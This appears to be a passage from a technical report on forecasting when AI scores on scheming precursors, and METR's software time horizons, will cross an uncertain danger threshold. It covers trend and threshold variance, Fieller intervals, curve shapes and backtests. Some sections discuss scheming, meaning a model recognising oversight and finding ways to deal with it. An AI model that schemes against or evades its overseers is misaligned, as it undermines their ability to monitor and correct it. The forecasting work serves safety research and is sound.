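| Threshold only | 1.8 to 4.3 |
| Both | 1.7 to 5.0 |

At the median date, the line's height has a variance of 0.40 and the threshold has a variance of 1.0, so the threshold accounts for 71% of the total. Today its share is 91% because the line's height is still fairly well known, and a crossing by now would require an unusually low threshold. The line's share grows with its error and passes half at about year 4.4, so the late end of the interval depends mostly on how slow the trend could be.

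Near the median, the standard deviation of the crossing date is about 0.91 years. It would fall to 0.77 years if an evaluator learned the trend exactly, and to 0.62 years if the evaluator instead halved the standard deviation of the threshold and learned nothing about the trend. Scoring more models would reduce uncertainty in the trend, while tests of full sabotage tasks would do more to reduce uncertainty in the threshold.

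The combined probability also does not show how much the experts disagree. Clark and colleagues warn that applying different thresholds to the same paths can produce distributions "with wildly different properties". Taken separately, the three invented experts' beliefs give an 80%, 34% and 5% probability of a crossing within a year. The average is 40%, slightly above the formula's 39%, because the formula replaces the three beliefs with one normal distribution.

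*On competing risk and degradation processes* uses the same kind of average for an item whose failure threshold is random. The item's distribution of failure times is a mixture of the distributions for each possible threshold, and it rises less sharply than they do. A developer who sees only the 39% might think that the experts agree on a moderate risk, when one thinks a crossing within the year is likely and another thinks it is very unlikely.

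### Why the interval is lopsided

Uncertainty in the threshold alone gives an interval that extends 1.3 years either side of the median date. Uncertainty in the trend alone gives an interval that extends 0.6 years before the median and 1.2 years after it. The second interval is asymmetric because calculating the date involves dividing by an uncertain slope.

At year 0.9, the trend line is 2.8 logits below a threshold of 1.5. At the fitted slope of 1.30 logits a year, it takes 2.2 years to reach the threshold. A slope of 1.77, near the top of the 90% range, cuts this to 1.6 years, while a slope of 0.83, near the bottom, extends it to 3.4 years. Although the two slopes are equally far from the fitted one, the slower slope moves the crossing date about twice as far.

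A common shortcut ignores this and treats the crossing date as normally distributed, with the standard deviation of 0.91 years. This gives a 90% interval of 1.6 to 4.6 years. Both ends are too early, the late end by almost half a year. *Model Evaluation in the Dark* (2025) proves a limit on the error of this kind of approximation. For the invented data, that limit is about 0.8 on a scale where the largest possible error is 1, so the limit rules out only the largest errors.

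### Fieller's interval

Statisticians have had an exact method for the trend part of this problem since the 1940s. Franz describes it as an application of Fieller's theorem, which gives confidence limits for a ratio of two uncertain quantities. One of his examples is finding the date at which a regression line reaches a given height.

The method holds the threshold fixed and asks of every possible date whether the data rule it out. A date t stays in the 95% interval if

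|m(t) − 1.5| ≤ 2.78 · √V(t)

On a chart, this means drawing the 95% confidence band around the fitted line and finding where the horizontal line at 1.5 logits enters and leaves the band. For the single line, these points are years 2.2 and 6.4. The symmetric shortcut at the same confidence level gives 1.7 to 4.4, which starts before today and ends two years too early.

The multiplier of 2.78 allows for s being an estimate. The probabilities and 90% intervals given so far treat s as known, so their tails are too thin. The true scatter around the line could plausibly be from 0.25 to 1.2 logits. Allowing for this uncertainty widens the 90% interval for the trend alone from years 2.5–4.3 to years 2.3–5.0. With the uncertain threshold included, the late end moves from year 5.0 to about 5.6. The probability of a crossing within a year stays at 39%, but the three-year probability falls from 93% to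 91%.

To include this in the simulation, the forecaster starts each draw by taking a value from a chi-squared distribution with four degrees of freedom, dividing four by that value, and multiplying s by the square root of the result. The forecaster then uses the new s to calculate the standard deviations in steps 1 and 2. This raises the chance of a negative slope from two in a million to about one in 200.

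In the fit with a post-training step, Fieller's interval for the crossing date starts at year 2.2 and has no upper end, because the slope could be zero and an almost flat line can take arbitrarily long to reach the threshold. The interval also includes every date before year −0.65, well before the first model. These dates correspond to negative slopes, where the line fell below 1.5 logits long ago and has kept falling.

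The missing upper end is informative, even though nobody believes the second branch. Franz shows that the interval has two ends only if the denominator is significantly different from zero. If it isn't, the data exclude either a limited range of dates, as here, or no dates at all. *Is the Linear Threshold Good Enough?* (2026) cites a 1987 proof by Gleser and Hwang that when the denominator could be zero, no method with the right coverage can produce intervals of finite average length. *A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios* (2007) concludes that a method that always produces two ends can fall short of its stated confidence by any amount.

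The ordinary bootstrap is such a method, and probably the one most forecasters would try first. Franz warns that if evaluators publish a crossing date only when the interval has two ends, the published intervals can contain the true date much less often than their stated confidence level implies. An evaluator whose six scores don't establish a trend should publish the open-ended interval, so that a regulator can see that the data can't rule out a crossing in a few months or one in the very distant future.

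The probability formula also shows this problem. For a straight line with an uncertain slope, Shat and Schwabe find that percentiles exist only up to Φ(b/SE), where b is the slope and SE is its standard error. For the single line, this limit is effectively 100%. For the fit with a post-training step, it is 95.7%, so the 95th percentile of the crossing date is about year 48 and the 96th doesn't exist.

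The early part of the distribution is much less strange. The same fit, with the uncertain threshold, gives a 27% probability of a crossing within a year, compared with 39% for the single line. A developer deciding whether to prepare can use either number without needing a forecast for year 48.

A forecaster may reasonably believe that precursor scores won't fall as models improve, and can exclude negative slopes from the simulation. The forecast should state this prior assumption. Excluding negative slopes removes the second branch of dates but not the long tail, since slopes just above zero remain.

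### When errors in the scores and the threshold are related

The formula adds the two variances because it assumes that the errors are independent. If they have a correlation of ρ, the total variance is

V(t) + σ² − 2ρσ√V(t)

The table applies the same correlation at every date.

| Correlation | Standard deviation of the crossing date (at the median) | Probability that the line has already crossed |
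|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1.10 years | 8% |
| 0 | 0.91 years | 6% |
| 0.5 | 0.67 years | 3% |

A positive correlation between the errors in the trend and the threshold narrows the distribution of crossing dates because the errors partly cancel. Suppose an evaluator sets the threshold by running scored models through a simulated attack. If the precursor test is too easy by 0.3 logits, every model's score is 0.3 too high, and so is the score at which attacks start to succeed. The gap between them is still correct, and the crossing date doesn't move. But if a panel picks a pass rate of 82% without looking at the tasks, only the scores are wrong, and the forecast is too early.

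A negative correlation between the threshold and the growth in precursor scores widens the distribution of crossing dates, because the two errors tend to move the date in the same direction. For example, a switch to models that reason internally could lower the threshold and also make precursor scores rise faster than the trend line predicts, and both effects would bring the crossing forward. A forecaster who treated the two as unrelated would underestimate the chance of an early crossing, which is more dangerous than overestimating it.

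ρ is hard to estimate from data because nobody has observed the threshold. A better approach is to list the causes that could affect both the line and the threshold, and put each into the simulation. For example, the forecaster draws the error from an easy test once and adds the same value to both. An error that affects the scores but not the threshold goes only into the line. The correlation then follows from the causes, and others can dispute each one separately.

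### When scheming needs more than one ability

According to Balesni and colleagues, a model must both recognize oversight and find a way to deal with it to scheme, so one precursor may not be enough. *Optimal Design of Stress Levels in Accelerated Degradation Testing* (2021) covers products with several kinds of wear. Each kind has its own path, threshold and failure time, and the product's failure time is a function of these separate times. For scheming, that function is the later of the two crossing dates if a model needs both abilities, or the earlier date if either ability is enough.

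Suppose a second precursor has the same trend and the same threshold distribution as the first. Each then has a 39% probability of crossing its threshold within a year.

| Relation between the two precursors | Both have crossed within a year | At least one has crossed within a year |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 15% | 62% |
| Correlation of 0.5 | 23% | 55% |
| Move together exactly | 39% | 39% |

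Requiring a second ability makes the forecast date later only to the extent that the two abilities are independent. If they are fully independent, the median date for having both is about year 3.6, half a year later than for one, but if they are perfectly correlated, the second requirement doesn't change the forecast.

Strong correlation seems more likely. The same improvements in general reasoning would probably help a model both to notice a test and to plan around it, so if one trend is steeper than expected, the other probably would be too. The threshold errors are also related, because an expert who overestimates how much ability scheming requires will probably do so for both precursors. Multiplying 39% by 39% would then give too low a forecast, and multiplying in each further ability would increase the error.

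In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) address a version of this problem for software ability rather than scheming. They estimate when AI will be able to do all the coding of a leading AI company's best engineer, but much faster and more cheaply. One of their two methods starts with AI that has mastered a set of research engineering tasks and adds up the time needed to close the remaining gaps, such as handling large codebases and working without feedback. They sample the gap sizes with a positive correlation because the difficulties are probably related.

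When abilities develop one after another and the forecast sums the gaps between them, correlation widens the forecast at both ends, because the gaps tend to be large together or small together and the total varies more. When scheming precursors develop side by side, correlation mainly makes it more likely that all of them arrive early. The forecaster therefore has to decide which way the abilities develop before choosing how to combine them.

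### METR's sensitivity analysis

Kwa and colleagues tested how far different sources of error could move their forecast of a one-month time horizon, which measures software ability and not scheming. They applied 10,000 random changes to the data for each source and recalculated the date each time:

- They redrew the tasks, the runs and the models, to allow for the limited number of each.
- They changed how the analysis weights similar tasks and how strongly it penalizes steep success curves, in ten combinations.
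- They multiplied each task's human time by a random factor, based on how much the recorded times vary.
- They fitted the trend to models from 2024 and 2025 only.

The resulting 80% interval was only about two years wide because the analysis assigned little probability to growth much slower than one doubling every eight months. Extrapolating the trend from 2024 and 2025 alone put half the probability in 2027 or earlier, but Kwa and colleagues had low confidence in that trend because it was based on only seven frontier models.

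The analysis sets σ to zero in the probability formula. It varies the trend in several ways but always extrapolates it to exactly 167 hours. Kwa and colleagues based that threshold partly on how soon new employees become useful, but onboarding can take from a few weeks to more than a year, according to a source they cite. If the threshold were one working year of 2,000 hours instead of one month, models would need 3.6 more doublings. At 207 days per doubling, they would cross the threshold two years later, a delay as long as the entire reported interval.

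A doubling in time horizon doesn't always mean the same increase in difficulty, which makes it hard to place a threshold range on this scale. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* finds that tasks hardly get harder for models as human time rises from 2 to 30 minutes. A threshold range covering that stretch would span nearly four doublings, but a model that reached the bottom would be close to reaching the top. Above 30 minutes, each doubling adds about the same difficulty. But METR's longest tasks take people about 30 hours, so nobody has checked whether this still holds at 167 hours.

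Kwa and colleagues say that their interval also leaves out future changes in the trend and differences between their tasks and real work, and that these account for "the majority of our uncertainty". They add that systematic errors could matter more than the random ones they tested. METR later found shorter doubling times, which shows that the trend did change.

Their own data give a rough size for the second omission. On a handful of real issues from METR's internal code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers, and the models' success rates fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. If the threshold should refer to a month of an experienced employee's work instead of a newcomer's, models would need another 2.3 to 4.2 doublings, which would take 1.3 to 2.4 years at the same pace.

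### A forecast with both ranges

Lifland and Jurkovic's other method extends METR's trend and treats both the trend and the threshold as uncertain. It starts from a time horizon of 15 minutes at 80% reliability in early 2025. The ranges in the table are 80% intervals.

| | Lifland | Jurkovic |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon required | 10 years (1 month to 1,200 years) | 1.5 months (16 hours to 2 years) |
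| Doubling time in March 2025 | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) |
| Forecast in April 2025 | 2027 (2025 to 2039) | 2027 (2025 to 2033) |

The required horizons differ by a factor of 80, but the median forecasts fall in the same year. This is partly because the simulation also lets growth speed up, which brings the dates of crossing distant thresholds closer together. In May 2025, Lifland revised the model and his forecast moved to 2029, with an interval from 2026 to 2052.

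In a rough calculation assuming steady exponential growth, Lifland's range of doubling times spreads the crossing date more than his threshold range does, even though the threshold range covers a factor of more than 14,000. With the doubling time fixed at 4.5 months, his threshold range puts the crossing between 3.5 and 8.7 years after the start. With the threshold fixed at 10 years, his range of doubling times puts it between 3.4 and 12.2 years.

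The invented data gave the opposite result because the line there has to climb only 1.6 logits from today to reach the threshold, so an error in the slope has little time to build up. Lifland's median threshold is 16 doublings away, so an error in the doubling time is multiplied by 16. The distance between the newest score and the threshold is a good first indication of whether to study the trend or the threshold, though a forecaster can't know in advance.

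Lifland and Jurkovic draw the doubling time from a lognormal distribution, which contains only positive values, so horizons keep growing in every draw and the method can't produce a forecast in which the threshold is never crossed. That is defensible for software ability, where the trend rests on years of data and many doublings. But a forecaster who used the same method for six scores on a scheming precursor would be assuming the upward trend that the scores are supposed to establish.

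## Allowing for a trend that speeds up or levels off

The interval from year 1.7 to year 5.0 assumes that the invented scores follow a straight line. In the probability formula, V(t) covers errors in the line's height and slope, but not the chance that the slope will change. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists this as a general limitation of trend extrapolation, which assumes continuity and can't predict breakthroughs or plateaus.

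### Bent curves through the same six scores

A forecaster can bend the invented line by adding a squared term:

y = −1.3 + 1.30·x + c·(x² − 0.36)

x is the time since the average release date, year 0.9, and the slope changes by 2c every year. The table shows results for five choices of bend, with the threshold at 1.5 logits. The last column also allows for the threshold's standard deviation of 1.0.

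| Change in slope each year | Typical distance of scores from the curve | Crossing date | Probability of a crossing within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.6 | 0.44 | 2.53 | 71% |
| +0.3 | 0.42 | 2.72 | 55% |
| 0 (straight line) | 0.41 | 3.06 | 39% |
| −0.3 | 0.42 | 4.57 | 24% |
| −0.6 | 0.43 | Never | 13% |

All five curves fit about equally well. The best-fitting bend is close to zero, but its 95% interval runs from −3.8 to +3.6, so it gives little support for the straight line.

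Progress could speed up if AI systems help with AI research, or slow down if computing power becomes scarcer. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that growth in METR's time horizon, which measures software ability and not scheming, stays proportional to growth in compute. If compute growth halved, the time horizon would take twice as long to double. In one of the paper's projections, OpenAI's compute grows at its past rate until about 2028 and more slowly after that.

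A flawed test can also produce a plateau. If 4 of the 40 invented tasks were impossible to pass, no model could score above 90%, or 2.2 logits. The experts gave a 24% probability that the threshold is higher than that, so scores could level off below the threshold while the models' real ability kept rising.

### A Bayesian reanalysis of METR's data

In *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* (February 2026, later updated), Jonas Moss compared several curves using METR's results for models up to GPT-5.2, which was released in December 2025.

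Where METR estimates the horizons and the trend in separate steps, Moss estimated everything together with an item-response model, a method from educational testing that infers students' ability and questions' difficulty from the same exam results. In its standard form, the probability that model m passes task i is

p = σ(aᵢ · (θₘ − dᵢ))

where θₘ is the model's ability, dᵢ is the task's difficulty and aᵢ is how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. (θ is the usual symbol for ability here, and has nothing to do with the threshold.) To express ability in human time, Moss made difficulty rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the time a person needs, plus a random amount for each task.

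The random amounts were large. A task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard as a typical task 4.7 times as long, and at two standard deviations the factor is about 23.

He then modelled ability as a curve over release dates, plus a random departure for each model. He tried four shapes:

- A linear curve, in which ability rises steadily and horizons therefore grow exponentially.
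- A quadratic curve, in which growth keeps accelerating.
- A power law, which can accelerate or slow down depending on an exponent estimated from the data.
- A saturating S-curve, in which ability approaches a ceiling.

The four curves fitted almost equally well. Their Brier scores, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the result, were all 0.067. Moss also estimated, on a logarithmic scale, how well each curve predicts results left out of the fit, and the best and worst differed by at most about six points.

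The forecasts were much further apart. The dates in the table are averages over the simulations, with 95% credible intervals in brackets. The longer threshold is 125 years, which Moss takes to be the horizon the AI Futures Project requires for an automated coder.

| Curve | Reaches a one-month horizon | Reaches a 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
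| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

For the longer threshold, the average crossing date from the quadratic curve is 18 months before the start of the linear curve's interval. Someone who saw only the linear result would think the date was known to within about 14 months.

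Moss acknowledges that the intervals are also too narrow even if each curve is right, because he treated the human times as exact. He let AI coding tools choose the priors and judged that the priors "appear reasonable enough". The choice may matter little for the fit to past results, where there is plenty of data, but he stresses that priors have a large effect on the forecasts. When he tried a fifth curve that rises to infinity at a particular date, the data hardly changed his prior for that date.

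The estimated exponent of the power law ruled out steadily slowing growth, at least within that family of curves. A plateau remained possible, because the saturating curve fitted the data as well as the others did.

### What threshold uncertainty costs on each curve

The table also shows that the effect of not knowing the threshold depends on the shape of the curve. A 125-year horizon is 1,500 times as long as a one-month horizon, a difference of 10.6 doublings.

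| Curve | Time from one month to 125 years | Average time per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 3.8 years | 4.4 months |
| Quadratic | 2.1 years | 2.4 months |
| Power law | 2.4 years | 2.7 months |

If two experts disagree over which of these thresholds is right, their crossing dates differ by nearly four years on the linear curve and about two on the quadratic one. The saturating curve reaches neither threshold. A small error in the threshold still moves the date by that error divided by the slope, measured at the crossing if the trend is curved.

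In the invented data, the threshold's standard deviation of 1.0 logits corresponds to 0.77 years of uncertainty in the crossing date on the straight line. On the curve whose slope rises by 0.3 a year, it corresponds to about 0.54 years, because scores are climbing faster when they reach the threshold. The curve whose slope falls by 0.3 a year peaks at 1.57 logits, so it crosses a threshold of 82% at year 4.57 but never crosses one of 83%.

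Research on the threshold is most useful if the trend is slowing, because the threshold then has a larger effect on the crossing date. A forecaster who samples thresholds but assumes a straight-line trend will overstate that effect if the trend is accelerating and understate it if the trend is levelling off.

The measuring scale can also make a trend appear to speed up or level off. A horizon of 125 working years is 13 doublings beyond METR's longest tasks, and *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* says there is no reason why difficulty should keep rising with task length at the present rate over that range. If difficulty barely rose over some range of task lengths, as it does between 2 and 30 minutes, models improving at a steady pace would pass through that range quickly and the horizon would seem to accelerate. The paper suggests plotting estimated ability without converting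 it to human time. On METR's data so far, the resulting chart looks almost the same as METR's own.

### Objections and corrections

Thomas Kwa, a lead author of METR's original paper, replied to Moss that METR's data go back to GPT-2 in 2019, and that most of the curves probably wouldn't fit the earlier years. He guessed that a straight line and a slightly accelerating power law would fit best. Moss refitted all four curves to the longer series. The largest gap in predictive fit shrank from about six points to about three, so the extra years didn't help choose between the curves. The longer series also has a kink that no single smooth curve fits well.

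One reader, Korenblit, then fitted two straight lines joined at a breakpoint. The break fell in early 2024, and the slope after it was more than seven times as steep as the slope before. A method that weights curves by predictive fit gave the broken line 64% of the weight against a single line. Korenblit called this result "a lean, not a clear win".

The other dispute was about 80% horizons. Moss distinguished a typical horizon, for a task of average difficulty for its length, from a marginal horizon, for a task picked at random from all those of that length. The marginal horizon is shorter because unusually hard tasks lower the success rate more than unusually easy ones raise it. Moss originally said that METR's figures were roughly typical horizons. Kwa objected that they are closer to marginal horizons, because METR fits its curve to all tasks of a given length, easy and hard. For a model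 he took to be Claude Opus 4.5, the reanalysis gave a typical horizon of 110 minutes and a marginal horizon of 5 minutes, compared with METR's figure of 42 minutes.

Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with METR, had built his own Bayesian version. He agreed that the marginal horizon is the right one to report, but his estimates for recent models were about twice METR's, while Moss's were far below METR's. He suspected that Moss had counted errors in METR's estimated human times as real differences in difficulty. In reply, Moss withdrew the claim that METR reports typical horizons, though he doubted that its figures were marginal horizons either. He also conceded that 80% estimates depend heavily on the prior.

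This dispute has a limited effect on the dates, and the size of the effect again depends on the curve. Replacing typical horizons with marginal ones delays both 80% crossings by 20 months on the linear curve but by only 10 or 11 months on the quadratic one. The post's summary puts the delay at no more than about a year, which holds for the quadratic curve and roughly for the power law, but not for the linear curve.

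### The growth parameter in the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model, which forecasts when AI could replace a leading AI project's coding staff, puts the shape of the curve into one number. This growth parameter sets how hard each doubling of the time horizon is compared with the one before. At 1, every doubling is equally hard. Below 1, each is easier than the last, and the total effort for infinitely many doublings is finite:

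total effort = effort for the first doubling / (1 − d)

where d is the parameter. At 0.92 the total is 12.5 times the first doubling, and at 1 it is infinite. According to Kwa, changing this parameter could move the model's date for an automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

The dispute began with the model's predecessor, Lifland and Jurkovic's forecast of April 2025. In its accelerating version, each doubling took 10% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, at the end of 2028, regardless of the threshold or the starting horizon. The two forecasters' required horizons differ 80-fold, which puts their crossing dates 28 months apart if every doubling takes 4.5 months, but only about eight months apart in the accelerating version.

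Critics objected that the forecasters had included no uncertainty in the 10% figure, and that their reasons supported faster growth in general but not this particular curve. Recent progress, for example, could equally reflect a one-time shift to a steeper straight line. Lifland accepted some of these points and dropped one of the arguments.

The team answered more fully in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which still favours accelerating growth but lets users choose steady or slowing growth instead. Its main argument for acceleration is that AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of every length, so the horizon must become infinite at some finite date. The team concedes that this depends on how one interprets very long horizons.

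That concession seems important because METR's horizon depends on how often a model succeeds, not on whether it does better than a person. A model that made one fatal mistake per 1,000 hours of human-equivalent work, on average, would have a 50% horizon of about 690 hours, even if every human expert did worse. An infinite value may also mean only that a formula has been applied beyond the range where it holds. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) describes a model of AI-driven research that also reaches infinity at a finite date. The researchers who proposed that model treat this as the point where it breaks down.

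The AI Futures team also admitted that its earlier forecast left out diminishing returns to software research, and that a bug exaggerated how much AI would speed up that research before coding was fully automated. Fixing these and other problems moved the median date for full coding automation about three to five years later. But the corrections mostly concern research speed, so they don't settle whether successive doublings get easier.

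Kokotajlo tested how much his own forecast depended on the shape of the trend. Assuming steady exponential growth moved his date for an automated coder from 2029 to 2034. Assuming steady growth at the faster recent pace, one doubling every four months, gave 2030, so estimating the slope from recent data removed most of the delay. He thought the recent speed-up was more likely a temporary boost from companies expanding reinforcement learning than the start of growth toward infinity, partly because progress on other benchmarks had sped up too.

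### Kwa's simpler model

Kwa responded by leaving the parameter out. The model in his February 2026 piece for METR, *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, has eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. He argues that time horizon is "too poorly defined to nail down this parameter", and that even rough estimates of how much AI speeds up research work would give tighter forecasts.

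The model has two equations:

S′ = (L / (1 − f))^α · C^ζ · S^(1 − β)

f = σ(v · (log(C·S) − log E))

S is the efficiency of AI software and S′ is its rate of improvement. L is human labour, C is compute, and f is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. As f rises, people concentrate on the remaining tasks, so research speeds up. The exponents α and ζ set the returns to labour and compute, and a higher β makes each further improvement harder to find. E is the level of C·S at which AI can do half the tasks, and v sets how quickly f rises beyond that.

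The median simulation passes 99% automation in 2032 (the note gives both mid-2032 and late 2032). The date depends most on β and v. Kwa spent about 15 hours on the model and calls the parameter values educated guesses.

A model without the growth parameter still assumes a shape for the trend. In the second equation, the logit of f is linear in the logarithm of C·S, much as the logit of the pass rate is linear in time in the invented forecast. Kwa chose this as a conservative assumption, along with two others: AI never automates quite all research, and faster progress on some tasks can't make up for slow progress on others. He also assumes that compute growth slows after 2029. The advantage of dropping the growth parameter is that people can check the model's inputs, for example by measuring how much AI speeds up researchers. Kwa expects any reasonable model to put superhuman AI researchers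 before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it. A saturating curve is one way to describe such a stall, so readers still have to judge how likely a stall is.

### Why past fit barely separates the curves

The scores contain almost no information about whether the trend is speeding up or leveling off. In the invented data, a curve whose slope rises by 0.3 a year and one whose slope falls by 0.3 a year are never more than 0.14 logits apart at the dates of the six models, while the smallest standard error of a score is 0.32. By year 4.8 they are 4.5 logits apart, so the choice between them matters for the forecast.

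An evaluator would need over 250 models from the same 1.8 years to place a bend of 0.3 two standard errors from zero, or about 13 models if releases continue at the present rate. The thirteenth would arrive after year 4, more than a year after both the straight line and the accelerating curve had crossed the threshold.

Moss's test of predictive fit is also weak for this purpose because it leaves out only one result at a time. A model's other results already reveal most of its ability, so the curve through all the models hardly affects the prediction. Leaving out whole models would be a harder test, especially if they were the newest.

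A large difference in fit can also mislead. Ge and colleagues fitted a single S-curve to METR's horizons and got a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. But they chose their curve to minimize this error in the horizons themselves, while METR minimized error in the logarithm, and Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair. Their curve grew fastest in June 2025, when the best measured horizons were around two hours. An S-curve of this kind levels off at twice its height at that point, or around four hours, but within a year METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours. Their more elaborate model, which separates reasoning from basic ability, gave much the same forecasts as METR's exponential until July 2026 and then diverged.

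### Ways to include the shape in a forecast

One option is to weight the curves by predictive fit. Some methods make a curve's weight proportional to the exponential of its score, so a gap of six points gives the better curve about 400 times the weight of the worse one, while a gap of three points gives it only 20 times the weight. Moss went from one of these gaps to the other by adding older models, and he didn't think the data favoured a curve in either case. Stacking, which Korenblit used, is less extreme and chooses the mixture of curves that best predicts the left-out results. Neither method can provide much information about the future when all the curves predict the available results equally well.

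A second option is to set the weights by judgement. Lifland and Jurkovic each gave roughly 40% to steady growth and 40% to accelerating growth. In the simulation for the invented data, the forecaster would first draw a shape using the chosen weights, then draw the line and the threshold. The forecaster should base the weights on evidence about causes, such as expected spending on compute or signs that AI is speeding up research, and should publish the weights.

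Forecasters can also use their judgement to widen the interval a model produces. In December 2025, Lifland adjusted the model's median date for an automated coder from late 2030 to mid-2032 and its 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085, mainly to allow for possible mistakes in the model and shortages of data. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* suggests, as a rule of thumb, expecting a trend to last about as long as it already has. The six invented AI models cover 1.8 years, so the rule would support the straight line until year 3.6. That includes the median crossing date of 3.06 but not the late end of the interval.

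The third option is to report each curve separately, as Moss did in his main tables. This is less convenient for a reader who wants one number, but a single number can hide how much the forecasts differ. In the invented data, equal weights on the straight line and the two curves with bends of 0.3 give a 39% probability of a crossing within a year, the same as the straight line alone. The accelerating curve alone gives 55%, and the slowing one gives 24%. Over three years, the mixture gives about 80%, while a crossing is almost certain under the accelerating curve and about as likely as not under the slowing one.

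An average date can be worse. In an example for the 125-year threshold at 80% success, Moss gives the quadratic curve and the power law equal weight and gets an average of about April 2031. The linear curve gives August 2034. Someone who gave equal weight to Moss's mixture and the linear curve would report December 2032, which is outside the linear curve's 95% interval and near the late end of the quadratic curve's.

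Mixing the curves is reasonable when they give similar forecasts over the period that matters, or when the weights rest on evidence that readers accept. Otherwise the forecaster should show the separate results beside the mixture. If a saturating curve gets 20% of the weight and never reaches the threshold, the mixture has no 90th percentile for the crossing date, and the 20% chance that the crossing never happens is just the weight the forecaster chose.

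## Checking the forecast against what happened

Curves that fit the old scores equally well can give very different forecasts, and forecasters need results from later models to tell which one was right. They can start checking before the crossing date with a backtest, in which they fit the trend to the models available at an earlier date and compare the forecast with the models that came afterwards. They repeat this from several dates and calculate coverage, the share of stated intervals that contained the result. Over many forecasts, 80% intervals should contain about 80% of the results, and if they contain only half, they are too narrow.

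### A backtest of the six invented models

The interval for a new model's score has to be wider than the interval for the trend line, because models scatter around the line. The variance for a new score is therefore V(t) from the probability formula plus s².

Suppose a forecaster first fitted the line at year 1.0, when only four of the invented models existed, and refitted it at year 1.4. The last column uses a threshold of 1.5 logits.

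| Forecast made | Models in the fit | Model forecast | Forecast pass rate (80% interval) | Actual pass rate | Crossing date from the same fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1.0 | 4 | B, year 1.4 | 28% (9% to 58%) | 45% | 3.85 |
| Year 1.0 | 4 | C, year 1.8 | 36% (10% to 75%) | 43% | 3.85 |
| Year 1.4 | 5 | C, year 1.8 | 52% (26% to 77%) | 43% | 2.78 |

All three intervals contain the result, partly because they are so wide. But the forecast crossing date moved more than a year earlier when B's second model arrived, then later again, to year 3.06, when C's did. A government that needed a year to prepare would have concluded at year 1.0 that it could wait until year 2.85 to start, and five months later that it had to start by about year 1.8.

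A forecaster can also get perfect coverage by always giving an interval from 0% to 100%, so statisticians use scores that penalise width as well as misses. A common score for an 80% interval is its width plus ten times the distance by which the result fell outside it, where lower is better. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* uses cross-validated scoring rules to compare ways of estimating METR's horizons. However, cross-validation leaves out some of the data at random, so it doesn't test whether a trend continues.

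### Why a few models give few tests

The three forecasts in the table are not independent. Two are for the same model, and two use the same trend line. That line was too shallow, so both forecasts based on it were too low.

A small number of tests provides little evidence about coverage, even if the tests are independent. If eight of ten 80% intervals contain the result, the true coverage could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%. Distinguishing 80% coverage from 60% would take about 30 independent tests, or about a decade at the pace of the invented releases.

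Predicting the next model's score accurately is also weak evidence that forecasts three years ahead will be accurate. If the slope is wrong by 0.5 logits a year, a forecast for a model 0.4 years away is off by 0.2 logits, which is less than the standard error of any of the six scores. Over three years, the same slope error puts the forecast off by 1.5 logits, or more than a year of progress. The six models span only 1.8 years, so they can't test a three-year forecast. METR's series, which starts in 2019, is long enough for about two non-overlapping three-year tests.

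A backtest checks only the trend. In the invented forecast, uncertainty about the threshold accounts for 71% of the variance at the median date, and no later score can show whether the experts set the threshold correctly.

Backtests also tend to make forecasts look more accurate than they would have been at the time. Someone refitting the line today already knows which scale and tests proved useful, and is using scores that the evaluator may have corrected since first publishing them. Forecasts published in advance are better evidence of accuracy.

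### The seven-month doubling time

The longest public record is for METR's time horizon, which measures software ability, not scheming. Kwa and colleagues (2025) estimated a doubling time of about seven months. The newest model in their data, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, has a horizon of 60 minutes on METR's current tasks. About 13 months after that model's release, METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at 16 hours or more.

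The table shows what different doubling times would have predicted for those 13 months, starting from 60 minutes.

| Doubling time | Basis | Doublings in 13 months | Predicted horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 207 days | Kwa and colleagues, 2019 to early 2025 | 1.9 | 3.8 hours |
| 166 days | Fast end of their 95% interval | 2.4 | 5.2 hours |
| 143 days | Kwa and colleagues, 2024 models only | 2.8 | 6.8 hours |
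| 131 days | METR in January 2026, models since 2023 | 3.0 | 8.1 hours |
| 89 days | METR in January 2026, models since 2024 | 4.4 | 22 hours |

Going from one hour to 16 hours takes four doublings, so each took about 99 days on average. The headline trend was therefore too slow by a factor of about two, and the fast end of its interval was also too slow, though by less. METR included models from 2025 in the fits for the last two rows, so those rows are not forecasts.

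The size of the miss depends on the model's measured horizon, which METR itself doesn't trust much, since it issued its warning about measurements above 16 hours with this result. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, a newsletter article, also puts the model at the upper edge of METR's range. But the conclusion would hold even if the true horizon were only eight hours, because the doubling time would then be 132 days, still shorter than anything in the original interval.

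A forecaster who watched only the long-run fit would have missed the faster growth since 2024. When METR re-estimated its series in January 2026, the doubling time since 2019 was 196 days with both the old and the new tasks, while the doubling time since 2024 was less than half that.

Whether a forecast passes can also depend on which version of the test the evaluator uses. GPT-5 came out 164 days after Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On the original tasks, a seven-month doubling time starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon predicts a horizon of 97 minutes for GPT-5. METR measured 138 minutes, with an interval of 68 to 281, so the forecast passes. On the expanded tasks, the same doubling time predicts 104 minutes, which is below the measured interval of 117 to 480, so the forecast fails.

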